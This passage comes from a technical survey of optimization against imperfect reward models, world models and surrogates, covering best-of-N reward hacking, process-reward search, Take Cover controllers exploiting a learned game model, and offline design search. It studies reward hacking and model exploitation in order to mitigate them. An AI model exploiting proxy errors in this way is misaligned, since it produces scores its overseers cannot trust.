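| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / +4.2 | +22.5 / +25.4 | +58.3 / +57.3 | +63.7 / +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / +5.2 | +11.5 / +14.4 | +27.4 / +27.5 | +30.5 / +29.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N made all four language models less accurate than a single draw, while pessimism kept them at or slightly above single-draw accuracy. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did better than pessimism in seven of eight cases, though usually by less than the margin of error. For Mistral-7B with Armo-RM, the improvement was about 10 percentage points smaller with pessimism than with best-of-N.

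The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues expected this, because best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they are here. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof instead of its final result.

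In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this kind of pessimism too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error on each answer from that answer's score.

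On GSM8K, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error did almost as well, with 80.3% at N = 512, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing typical answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network was not trained on, the accuracy of best-of-N fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy with the corrected score fell to 11.0%, while using the prediction error alone gave 22.1%.

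The useful amount of caution may also vary from question to question. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it to the tail of the reward scores, applying more pessimism when the tail is heavy.

### Counting wins instead of reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable verdict on best-of-N. It measures success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. It also measures the reward model's accuracy by comparing pairs of answers. The *pairwise error*, written δ here, is the probability that the reward model ranks two answers from the base model incorrectly, with wrongly predicting a tie or missing one counting as half an error.

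Their bound for best-of-N again has two terms:

win-rate regret ≲ N·δ·ln(1/δ) + (the comparator's excess over M times the base model)

where M = N/ln(1/δ). The excess is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability, added up over all answers. For the comparator that gives one excellent answer 1,000 times as often as the base model does, the excess at M = 100 is only 0.0009. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can have a much better guarantee than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The difference is at most a logarithmic factor.

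A large N still leads to reward hacking. The error term now grows in proportion to N rather than to √N. If the reward model misjudges one pair in a hundred, the term is about 0.046N and reaches 1 at N = 22, so the theorem guarantees little unless the reward model is very accurate. In the million-design example, a design's win rate against a random design is almost equal to its true value, so the expected regret in wins also falls and then rises as N grows.

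The two papers' mathematical results are compatible. In both, best-of-N needs a well-chosen N and a base model that sometimes gives good answers. When every answer is either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward are equivalent objectives, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. They differ on whether the size of a reward should count, which affects how they measure both success and the reward model's error.

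Suppose that 999 in 1,000 answers are worth between 0 and 0.1, and the remaining one is worth 1. A method that returns an answer worth 0.1 instead of the exceptional one loses 0.9 in true reward. But its answer beats 99.9% of all answers, so its win rate is only about 0.05 percentage points lower. The lower bounds in the earlier paper rely on rare answers like this one, which greatly affect expected reward but barely change win rate.

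A small pairwise error doesn't imply a small mean squared error, or vice versa. Doubling every score leaves all choices the same and the pairwise error at zero, but can make the mean squared error very large. If most answers are nearly equal in value, tiny errors can scramble their ranking while the mean squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

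Win rate is arguably the more natural objective for open-ended tasks, because people compare answers and nobody observes a numerical true reward. This argument is persuasive for choosing between two drafts of a story, but less so when some answers are dangerous, because win rate can count a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one as the same loss.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that stays reliable as N grows. It draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores and returns one of them at random. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it differently, as the exact solution to a penalized search problem. Its error term is M·δ, which doesn't depend on N. They prove that its win rate can be far higher than that of chi-squared pessimism. Because someone has to choose M, they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method where this protection isn't needed.

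*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons and does not assume a numerical reward. Its method, Best-of-Nash, estimates which answer people would prefer in each pair of the N answers, then finds the mixture of answers that does best against its strongest rival. The guarantee again has the form of an error multiplied by a measure of coverage.

### Searching step by step

Best-of-N scores only complete answers. For long problems, a program can instead score partial solutions with a *process reward model*, which estimates after each step how promising the solution is. The program keeps the few with the highest scores, extends each in several ways and repeats. This spends less computation on attempts that look unlikely to succeed, but if the scores are wrong, the program can discard every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

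*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how search guided by a process reward model fails. The simplest version keeps one partial solution at a time, and it fails as soon as a hopeless candidate outscores every viable one. Drawing more candidates makes it likelier that at least one is viable, but it also gives more hopeless ones the chance to score highly by luck. The risk accumulates over steps, so if each step has at least a 5% chance of losing the last viable solution, the search still has one after 20 steps at most 36% of the time. Keeping m partial solutions instead of one reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the search still fails if m hopeless candidates outscore every viable one.

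Their remedy is to choose the m partial solutions as a group, by maximizing

total score − B·√(sum of similarities)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the group, including each solution paired with itself. The similarity, measured using the process reward model's internal representation, is 1 for identical solutions and close to 0 for very different ones. The program subtracts 16B for 16 identical solutions, but only 4B for 16 unrelated ones.

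The subtracted amount is a worst-case error radius for the group. Joo and Klabjan assume that similar solutions have similar errors, and B limits both the size of the errors and how sharply they change from one solution to another. They prove that, under these assumptions, the group's total error can reach this radius but not exceed it. The corrected score is therefore a lower bound on the group's true total value. A uniform error bound of B alone would give a radius of 16B for every group of 16, so subtracting it would never change the choice. Accounting for similarity makes the radius differ between groups, because near-copies may all be overrated for the same reason.

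B is unknown in practice, so Joo and Klabjan usually estimate it from how much the process reward model's scores vary within a partial solution. The lower bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold. They tested the method with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a budget of 64 solutions at a time.

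| Method | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Phi | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 88.4 | 89.6 | 76.8 | 65.8 |
| Step-by-step search, raw scores | 87.5 | 91.4 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| Step-by-step search, radius subtracted | 89.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 70.2 |

With raw scores, step-by-step search was no better than best-of-N for Qwen, even though it used more detailed feedback. Subtracting the radius improved three of the four results and slightly lowered the fourth. The gains were modest, but larger on the harder problems.

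Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the scores for 100 of the MATH-500 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by 12.7% of its noise-free level with raw scores and by 1.4% with the radius subtracted. On the same problems, they removed the last stage of the search for the best group, which swaps solutions in and out as long as the corrected score improves. Accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, a difference of only two problems, but this suggests that optimizing the corrected score harder does no harm and may help.

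## A game-playing agent trained inside a learned world model

A *world model* replaces an agent's whole environment by predicting what will happen after each action, whereas a reward model replaces only the person who judges an answer. The agent can practise inside the world model when real practice would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The options x are again policies, f(x) is a policy's score in the real environment, and g(x) is its score inside the model.

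Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed agents of this kind in 1990, with one neural network to predict the world and another to choose actions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from a video game entirely inside a learned model of the game.

### A copy of the game

The scene, Take Cover, comes from VizDoom, a version of the shooter Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

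Ha and Schmidhuber proceeded in five steps:

1. They recorded the images and actions from 10,000 games of random play.
2. They trained a network to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It predicts a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and the copy of the game draws one of them at random.
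4. They set up a controller, a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable weights. It chooses each action from the 64 numbers and the contents of the second network's memory.
5. They evolved the weights inside the copy. In each generation, 64 variants of the controller played 16 games each, and the next generation resembled the variants that had survived longest.

The controller trained only inside the learned model, never in the real game. The model was accurate only on average, because both of its networks had learned by reducing their mean error over images from random play. A random player survives for about 210 steps, so the recordings contained little skilled play. The mean error also gave no extra weight to details that mattered for survival. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the paper, note that the first network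 reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail. Yet the learned model couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room.

### Fireballs that never came

A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random the copy is. At low temperatures, the copy nearly always produces the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes unlikely outcomes more common and fireballs less predictable. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives the average number of steps survived ± standard deviation.

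| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 | |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better than random play in the game. At 1.15, it survived longer in the game than in the model and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

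Two different faults produced the false scores. In early experiments, evolution found controllers whose movements kept the monsters in the copy from ever firing during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. These tricks were easy to find because the controller could read the second network's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the game program's internal memory instead of just seeing the screen.

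At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters didn't fire, no matter what the player did. A temperature τ usually works by raising each outcome's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 5% chance of firing at the next step, a temperature of 0.50 cuts this to 0.3%, and 0.10 cuts it to less than one in a trillion. Almost every controller then gets a perfect score, so evolution can't select the better players. The footbridge firm's simulator A was harmless because its error was the same for every design, whereas here the model value is the same for nearly every policy.

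A higher temperature fixed both faults. It brought the fireballs back, with a probability of 7% instead of 5% in this example when τ is 1.15. It also made tricks unreliable, since extinguishing a fireball takes a particular sequence of predictions, which randomness disrupts. Dodging works under many variations, so evolution selected for it. Engineers add noise to physics simulators for the same reason. Too much randomness makes the copy too hard to learn from, though the controller evolved at 1.30 at least performed more consistently from game to game than the one evolved at 1.15.

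Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature, because choosing by scores inside the model would have led them to 0.10. A footnote in *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) reports a failed attempt to reproduce these results, so the benefit of temperature may also be fragile. The paper's method adds randomness differently, by switching off random parts of the world model while the controller trains inside it. These controllers did better in the real environment. The paper's explanation is that a controller can exploit a fixed model more easily than one that keeps changing.

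For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between the learned model and the real game. The controller would play some real games, the recordings would go into the training data, and both the model and the controller would train again. They also suggested rewarding the controller for reaching real situations that the model predicts badly, so that the new data would cover them.

### What a bound on one-step error guarantees

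Suppose instead that the world model had a uniform error bound δ, meaning that for any state and action, it assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next states. If δ = 0.01, at least 99% of the predicted probability is assigned correctly at every step.

The *simulation lemma* turns this into a bound on the value of whole policies. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it for agents that learn about their environment by exploring. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that count. No policy can be worth more than h. If the model has the right rewards, the lemma says that its error on any policy's value is at most

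γδh²

The horizon appears squared because an early mistake can affect every later reward, and each step is another chance to make one. The standard proof adds δ for every step, so after 200 steps with δ = 0.01, it allows for 200% of the probability to be in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. After 200 steps, that is still 13%. Their bound on the value error is

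h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01. The last column gives an upper limit on the regret, which is twice the tight bound by the same argument as the 2ε bound.

| Effective horizon, h | Original bound | Tight bound | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,818 |

At a horizon of 10, the optimizer loses at most about a sixth of the highest possible value. At 100, it could lose nearly all of it, and at 1,000 the bound on regret is higher than any policy's value. For errors in the reward function, the bound is the same fraction of the highest possible value at every horizon.

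Lobel and Parr show that their bound is the best possible. In their example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model has a chance δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on. The worst modelling error therefore acts like an extra chance at each step that the game will end.

In Take Cover, an average survival of 210 steps corresponds to a risk of death of about 0.5% per step, if the risk is constant. A model that was right about everything except that players can die would then have a one-step error of only about 0.005, but it would predict a perfect score for every player.

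The bound on regret is nearly attainable too. Suppose an optimizer with an effective horizon of 100 must choose between a job and a lottery. The job actually pays 1 at every step, and the lottery never pays anything. In the model, the job has a 1.02% chance per step of ending for good, and the lottery has the same chance per step of a win that pays 1 at every step from then on. The one-step error is only 0.0102, but under the model the job is worth 49.8 and the lottery 50.2, so the optimizer chooses the lottery and gets 0 instead of 100. At an effective horizon of 10, the job would be worth 9.2 under the same model and the lottery 0.8, so the optimizer would correctly choose the job.

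### Almost every imperfect model reverses some ranking

Choosing the lottery is an example of *model exploitation*, in which an optimizer finds a policy that scores well only because the model is wrong. The term became common after Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment and a 2019 paper on when to trust a learned model. A formal definition came later, from work on reward functions.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking by how the true reward and the proxy rank policies, not by how much their values differ. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, one better by the true reward and the other better by the proxy. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. They proved that when the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, no such pair exists only if both rewards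 rank all policies identically or one of them is constant across policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive, since almost every useful proxy fails it. They argue that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward, and that reward hacking has occurred only if optimizing the proxy takes the true reward below that threshold.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to world models. A model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable whenever the set of policies allows small changes to the action probabilities in every direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases in which every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality.

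The proof is geometric. At any policy, one direction of change raises the true value fastest and one raises the model value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the model value and lowers the true value. The policies just before and just after this change form a reversed pair. A model has no reversed pairs only if the two directions agree at every policy, and the paper shows that it must then rank all policies correctly.

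Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't rule out a reversal, because the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best. But if every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best, the agent loses at most 0.1 by choosing the wrong one. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists, so it doesn't establish how much an optimizer would lose.

Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies partly solves the problem for reward functions. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from a degenerate case, some proxy ranks the listed policies as the true reward does except for creating or breaking ties. World models have no such guarantee, but the paper's counterexample isn't alarming. Every possible world model ranks its three policies correctly, so no model's ranking can differ from the true one even by a tie.

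### The safe horizon

Since reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also asks how large they can be. It measures a reversal by the smaller of two differences, the amount by which one policy is truly better and the amount by which the model prefers the other. For a one-step error δ and rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can be larger than v if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½·[1 + v + √((1 − v)² + 4v/δ)]

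This is the *safe horizon*. With δ = 0.01 and v = 1, it is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, it is 101 steps, so a model 100 times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. A simpler rule, √(v/δ), gives slightly shorter horizons of 10 and 100 steps.

The safe horizon follows from the tight simulation lemma. Let ε be that lemma's bound on the value error of any policy. If policy b is truly better than policy c but the model prefers c, the two value errors together must account for the whole disagreement:

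[f(b) − f(c)] + [g(c) − g(b)] ≤ 2ε

If both differences were larger than v, their sum would be more than 2v, so ε would exceed v. The safe horizon is the longest for which the lemma gives ε ≤ v. When b is the best policy and c has the highest model value, the first difference is the regret and the second can't be negative, so the same inequality gives the 2ε bound on regret.

The two results are therefore consistent. If bridge designs can vary continuously, even a simulator accurate to within a gram will probably put some pair of nearly identical designs in the wrong order, but a firm that trusts it will still choose a design at most two grams worse than the best.

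Small reversals do not guarantee safety, however. In the job and lottery example, the job is truly better by 100, but the model prefers the lottery by 0.5, so the size of the reversal is only 0.5. An engineer who checked only that no reversal was larger than 1 would accept this model and lose the full 100. Staying within the safe horizon is a stronger condition because it keeps ε below v, which limits the regret to 2v.

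The guarantee is also very conservative for many models. In an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10, the paper compares the truth with two inaccurate models found by computer search. The first had a one-step error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while the tight bound was 8.79. The second had a one-step error of 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35, while the bound was 8.52. The less accurate model had the smaller reversal, so one-step error alone is a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is.

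### Repairing the model

One remedy is to find and correct the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes doing this with human judgements about imagined events. For example, a faulty world model of a maze may let an agent pass through walls. Anyone can see that this is unrealistic, though few people could write down the correct transition probabilities.

The question has to be which of two imagined routes is more realistic. Someone who is asked which is better might well prefer a route that cuts through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. A reward learned from that answer would encourage the agent to exploit the model's error.

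RENEW trains three copies of the world model and looks for situations in which their predictions disagree. It collects judgments about which of several imagined next steps is the most realistic in those situations, then adjusts the model to make the preferred step more probable. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly in mazes of four sizes, before and after training on 1,600 such comparisons.

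| Method | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Comparisons from random situations | 89.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| RENEW | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Choosing the situations by disagreement helped at every maze size, though the advantage was small in the larger mazes. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, comparisons from random situations made the model's predictions worse, while RENEW, which chooses situations by disagreement, improved them.

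These results measure prediction accuracy, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test whether agents trained in the repaired mazes did better in the real ones. An average accuracy of 94.9% still leaves about one transition in 20 wrong, and a planner looking for a shortcut can exploit a single false gap in a wall. A program that knew the true transitions gave all the answers, so the cost and reliability of human answers are unknown. Comparisons also carry little information, since training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

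### Planning a few steps at a time

Another remedy is to keep the horizon short. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans a few steps ahead in the model, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Every plan therefore starts from a real observation, and errors accumulate over only a few steps. With a one-step error of 0.01, the predicted total of the next three rewards can be off by at most about 0.06 out of 3.

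Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked such a planner for model exploitation. The task was to swing a two-part pendulum upright, and the planner looked 15 steps ahead. They compared predicted and actual returns over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. They think the short horizon and constant replanning are the likely reasons. The check covered only one task, and they warn that models of other environments may be less accurate.

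Weak optimization pressure may also have helped. The planner considered only five candidate plans, based on an already trained policy's suggestions, and adjusted each one once. This took 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for two older planners in the same study. Spieler and Behnke suggest that staying close to the trained policy makes the planner less likely to reach situations where the model is unreliable. In other tests, longer horizons and more rounds of adjustment sometimes lowered the real score.

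A short plan leaves out everything that happens after its last step, so planners usually add a learned estimate of the final state's value, which can also be wrong. On Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog learns to run, the widely used planner TD-MPC2 overestimated these values early in training and underestimated them by the end. With a related planner, BMPC, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns. Returns were also lower when separately trained value estimates disagreed.

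Spieler and Behnke therefore lowered the score of plans on which the estimates disagreed. This usually helped their own planner a little, but it made TD-MPC2 worse on average in all three groups of tasks they tried. In one group, TD-MPC2's mean score fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because its score on a single task, reaching for a point with the left hand, fell from 5,037 to 399.

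## Designs optimized against a model fitted to old data

The agent that learned Take Cover inside a model could try its policies in the real game, but in *offline model-based optimization* the optimizer gets no new measurements before it chooses its final designs. It has a fixed set of old designs, such as proteins, materials or robot shapes, each with a measured value. It fits a model, called a *surrogate*, to these measurements and searches for the designs with the highest surrogate scores. This is useful when each new measurement requires synthesizing a molecule or building a robot.

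*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) explains how such a search can beat every design in the data. Suppose a bridge's strength is the sum of contributions from its deck and its cables. The best deck may be in one old bridge and the best cables in another, and a search using a surrogate that has learned both contributions can combine them. But the search can only find this combination by considering designs outside the data, where the surrogate may be badly wrong.

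### Climbing the surrogate

The simplest search is *gradient ascent*:

1. Fit the surrogate g to the old designs by reducing its mean squared error.
2. Start from one of the best old designs.
3. Compute the gradient ∇g(x), the direction in which the surrogate score rises fastest.
4. Move the design a little way in that direction, from x to x + η∇g(x), where η controls the size of the step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times and return the last design.

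Suppose the footbridge firm makes its standard girder x decimetres deeper, and the true gain in failure load is 20x − x² tonnes. Extra depth helps up to 10 decimetres, after which the added weight does more harm than good. The firm has tested only x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best-fitting line is 2 + 16x, with a mean absolute error of 1.6 tonnes on these tests. Each step of gradient ascent on this line, with step size η = 1/8, adds 2 decimetres.

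| Steps taken | Added depth | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 66 | 64 |
| 1 | 6 | 98 | 84 |
| 2 | 8 | 130 | 96 |
| 3 | 10 | 162 | 100 |
| 4 | 12 | 194 | 96 |
| 6 | 16 | 258 | 64 |
| 8 | 20 | 322 | 0 |

The first three steps improve the girder, although by the third the surrogate overrates it by 62 tonnes. After that, the true gain falls while the prediction keeps rising at the same rate, so the firm sees no reason to stop in the predictions.

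Neural-network surrogates are more flexible than a straight line, but they can fail in the same way. In Ant, a Design-Bench task, the optimizer chooses 60 numbers that set the size, angle and position of a four-legged robot's limbs to make it run fast. The benchmark includes 25,009 shapes scored in a physics simulator, but withholds the best ones from the optimizer. On a scale where the worst shape in the full collection scores 0 and the best scores 1, the best visible shape scores 0.565. Gradient ascent on a surrogate started from the 128 best visible shapes and took 200 steps. The best of the 128 results had a true score of 0.293, averaged over eight runs, so returning the starting shapes unchanged would have been better.

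### Conservative training

One remedy is to lower the surrogate's scores in the places where the search is likely to go. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, run gradient ascent from the old designs again and again while the surrogate is still training. They then train it to minimize

½ × (mean squared error on old designs) + α × (mean score of reached designs − mean score of old designs)

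Here the reached designs are those where gradient ascent ends. Subtracting the mean score of the old designs keeps training from simply lowering all the surrogate's scores. As the surrogate changes, ascent finds new overestimates, and training lowers those too. The final search takes 50 steps, the same number as the searches during training, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the surrogate's overestimates.

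For the girder, the best straight line under this rule can be found exactly. The table shows where eight steps of ascent lead from the best old girder, at 4 decimetres.

| α | Slope of the line | Final added depth | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 322 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 114 | 96 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 58 | 96 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 37 | 75 |

Moderate caution brings the search close to the best depth. With α = 30, the search barely moves beyond the data and misses a quarter of the possible gain.

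Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the mean surrogate score of the designs that ascent reaches is no higher than their mean true value. This puts into practice Langlois's advice to err on the low side, but it bounds only the average. With α = 2, ascent from the five old girders ends at depths of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean predicted gain and the mean true gain are both 98 tonnes, so the bound holds. But the surrogate overrates the girder at depth 12, which the firm would build, by 18 tonnes.

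The proof also assumes that the true value changes smoothly from one design to the next. That is doubtful for D'Kitty, another four-legged robot in the benchmark, because a slight change in the angle of one leg can ruin its performance. Even a perfect one-sided bound would limit only disappointment (how far the chosen design falls short of its predicted value), not regret (how far it falls short of the best design).

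The next table compares the two kinds of surrogate on five tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and each cell gives the true score of the best one, with the median in brackets.

| Task | Best old design | Ordinary surrogate | Conservative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot shape) | 0.565 | 0.293 (0.134) | 0.944 (0.519) |
| D'Kitty (robot shape) | 0.884 | 0.874 (0.509) | 0.949 (0.885) |
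| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 1.035 (0.092) | 2.056 (0.375) |
| Superconductor (material) | 0.400 | 0.518 (0.476) | 0.439 (0.386) |
| TF Bind 8 (DNA sequence) | 0.439 | 0.977 (0.609) | 0.973 (0.497) |

Conservative training helped on all three robot tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the conservative surrogate's shorter search, since the ordinary surrogate's search took 200 steps. When Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score at each step, it stayed high with the conservative surrogate. With the ordinary surrogate, it was good at a hand-picked number of steps and then fell, and an engineer without access to true scores could not pick that number.

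On Ant, Hopper and Superconductor, however, the median design from the conservative surrogate was worse than the best old design. The high scores therefore depend on testing all 128 proposals and keeping the best, which a firm that can build only one bridge cannot do. Caution may also have lowered scores on Ant, where an evolutionary search on an ordinary surrogate averaged 1.214, although its results varied enormously from run to run.

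On Superconductor, where the aim is a high critical temperature, the conservative surrogate did clearly worse than the ordinary one. But the "true" temperatures in this task come from another learned model, fitted to a larger set of measurements, so the ordinary surrogate's lead could partly reflect errors that the two models share. TF Bind 8 avoids this problem because biologists have measured every possible sequence. The optimizer has data on about half of them, which is probably why an ordinary surrogate does so well there.

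### Ranking instead of predicting

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* that the surrogate only has to score near-optimal designs above the rest, because the optimizer uses the scores only to choose. They conclude that the size of the error is the wrong thing to reduce. A design is near-optimal if its true value is within some tolerance of the best. The *ranking error* is the probability that the surrogate scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random design from the rest. Simulator A, which overrated every footbridge by 20 tonnes, has a ranking error of zero. The pairwise error used for language models is similar, except that it compares two answers from the base model.

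The surrogate can train only on pairs of old designs. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

ranking error ≤ ranking error on training pairs + mismatch + sampling terms

The sampling terms depend on how flexible the surrogate is and how many old designs there are. A surrogate's ranking error on training pairs can differ from its ranking error on pairs of one near-optimal and one poor design. The *mismatch* is the largest such difference among all surrogates the training could produce. Collecting more old designs of the same kind doesn't reduce the mismatch.

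The girder shows how large the mismatch can be. The straight line ranks all five tested girders correctly. Suppose, though, that every added depth from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and that a girder is near-optimal if its gain is within 4 tonnes of the best. The near-optimal girders are then those with an added depth between 8 and 12. The line scores them above all the shallower girders but below all the deeper ones. Shallower and deeper girders are equally likely, so the line's ranking error is 50%, the same as random guessing.

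For surrogates trained on squared error, the corresponding bound is

ranking error ≤ (8/γ²) × (mean squared error on old designs + sampling terms)

where γ is the smallest true difference between a near-optimal design and a poor one. With γ = 0.1, the multiplier is 800. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking has the better guarantee, but the comparison is uneven. The proof for squared error assumes that half of the training designs are near-optimal, so that bound contains no mismatch term. A simpler argument for ranking is more convincing: training on squared error uses up some of the surrogate's flexibility on the exact values of poor designs, which the optimizer never needs.

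Ranking error is also an average, so it has the same weakness as mean squared error. In the earlier example of a million bridge designs, the model is exact except for one worthless design, which it scores at 1.1. If the best 1% count as near-optimal, the worthless design outranks all of them, but it is only one of the other 990,000 designs, so the ranking error is about one in a million. The firm still builds the worthless bridge because it has the highest score. Lyu and colleagues prove no bound on the true value of the chosen design, and this example shows that a low ranking error can't provide a useful one.

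If at least one near-optimal design outscored every poor one, the top-scoring design would be near-optimal, and the regret would be no more than the tolerance. A surrogate could meet this condition despite errors that a uniform bound would count, such as a constant bias or a stretched scale. But the condition has to hold for every poor design the search could reach, so ranking doesn't avoid the average-case problem. A surrogate trained only on rankings also gives the firm no forecast in tonnes, so the firm can't discover by testing the finished bridge that the surrogate overrated it.

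### Training on better pairs

Lyu and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by choosing the training pairs. Their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), uses the top fifth of the old designs as substitutes for near-optimal ones. Nine in ten training pairs combine a design from this group with one from the rest, and the others combine two designs from the top group. Training penalizes the surrogate unless it scores the better design higher by a set margin. The method can help only to the extent that the best old designs resemble the best possible ones.

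The first test used the Branin function, a standard problem with two variables and three equally high peaks. The surrogates were trained on only the worst 60% of the sampled points. A surrogate trained on squared error smoothed the peaks away, while DAR recovered all three. DAR also had the lowest ranking error, but every surrogate's error rose when the test included designs further from the data.

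On five Design-Bench tasks, DAR had the best average rank of seven methods, 1.6. RaM, an earlier method that trains on rankings across the whole data set, came second at 2.6, but on every task the difference between the two was smaller than the standard deviation of RaM's own results. When its margin was 0.1 instead of 0.4, DAR did no better than RaM on any of the tasks, and an engineer with only old data would have no direct way to tell which margin was better.

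### When good designs are far from the data

Lyu and colleagues also bound the mismatch by a sum of distances, one of which is the average distance from near-optimal designs to the nearest old design. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions if good designs are too far from the old ones. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it only gives an upper limit on the error that rises with distance, which allows large errors but doesn't make them inevitable. The sum also includes the full width of the data set, so the limit can be high even when the best designs are in the data.

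The girder example is a counterexample to the stronger claim. If the firm fits a parabola instead of a straight line, it recovers 20x − x² exactly from the five tests, because the parabola happens to have the right form. The search then finds the best depth, 6 decimetres beyond the deepest girder tested. When the right form is unknown, a design's distance from the data is a good reason to distrust the model's prediction for it, as the Branin results suggest.

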